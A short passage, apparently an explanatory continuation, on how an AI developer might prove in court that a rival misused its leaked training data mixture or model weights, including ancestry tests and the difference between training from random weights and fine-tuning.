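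The developer would have the most trouble proving that a rival used its data mixture. The rival may have arrived at similar proportions through its own experiments, and it could have estimated the largest shares from the leaked file. The developer would need to find an unusual matching detail in the rival's records, such as the same sudden increase in mathematics data at the same point in training.

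The developer could more easily prove that the rival used the successor's weights if the court ordered the rival to hand over its own model's weights. The developer trained the successor from new random weights, so if an ancestry test matched the rival's model to the successor, the leaked file could not explain the match. If the developer had instead made the successor by further training last year's model, anything built on the leak would also be related to the successor. The developer would then have to show that the rival's weights contained changes the developer had made after the leaked version.
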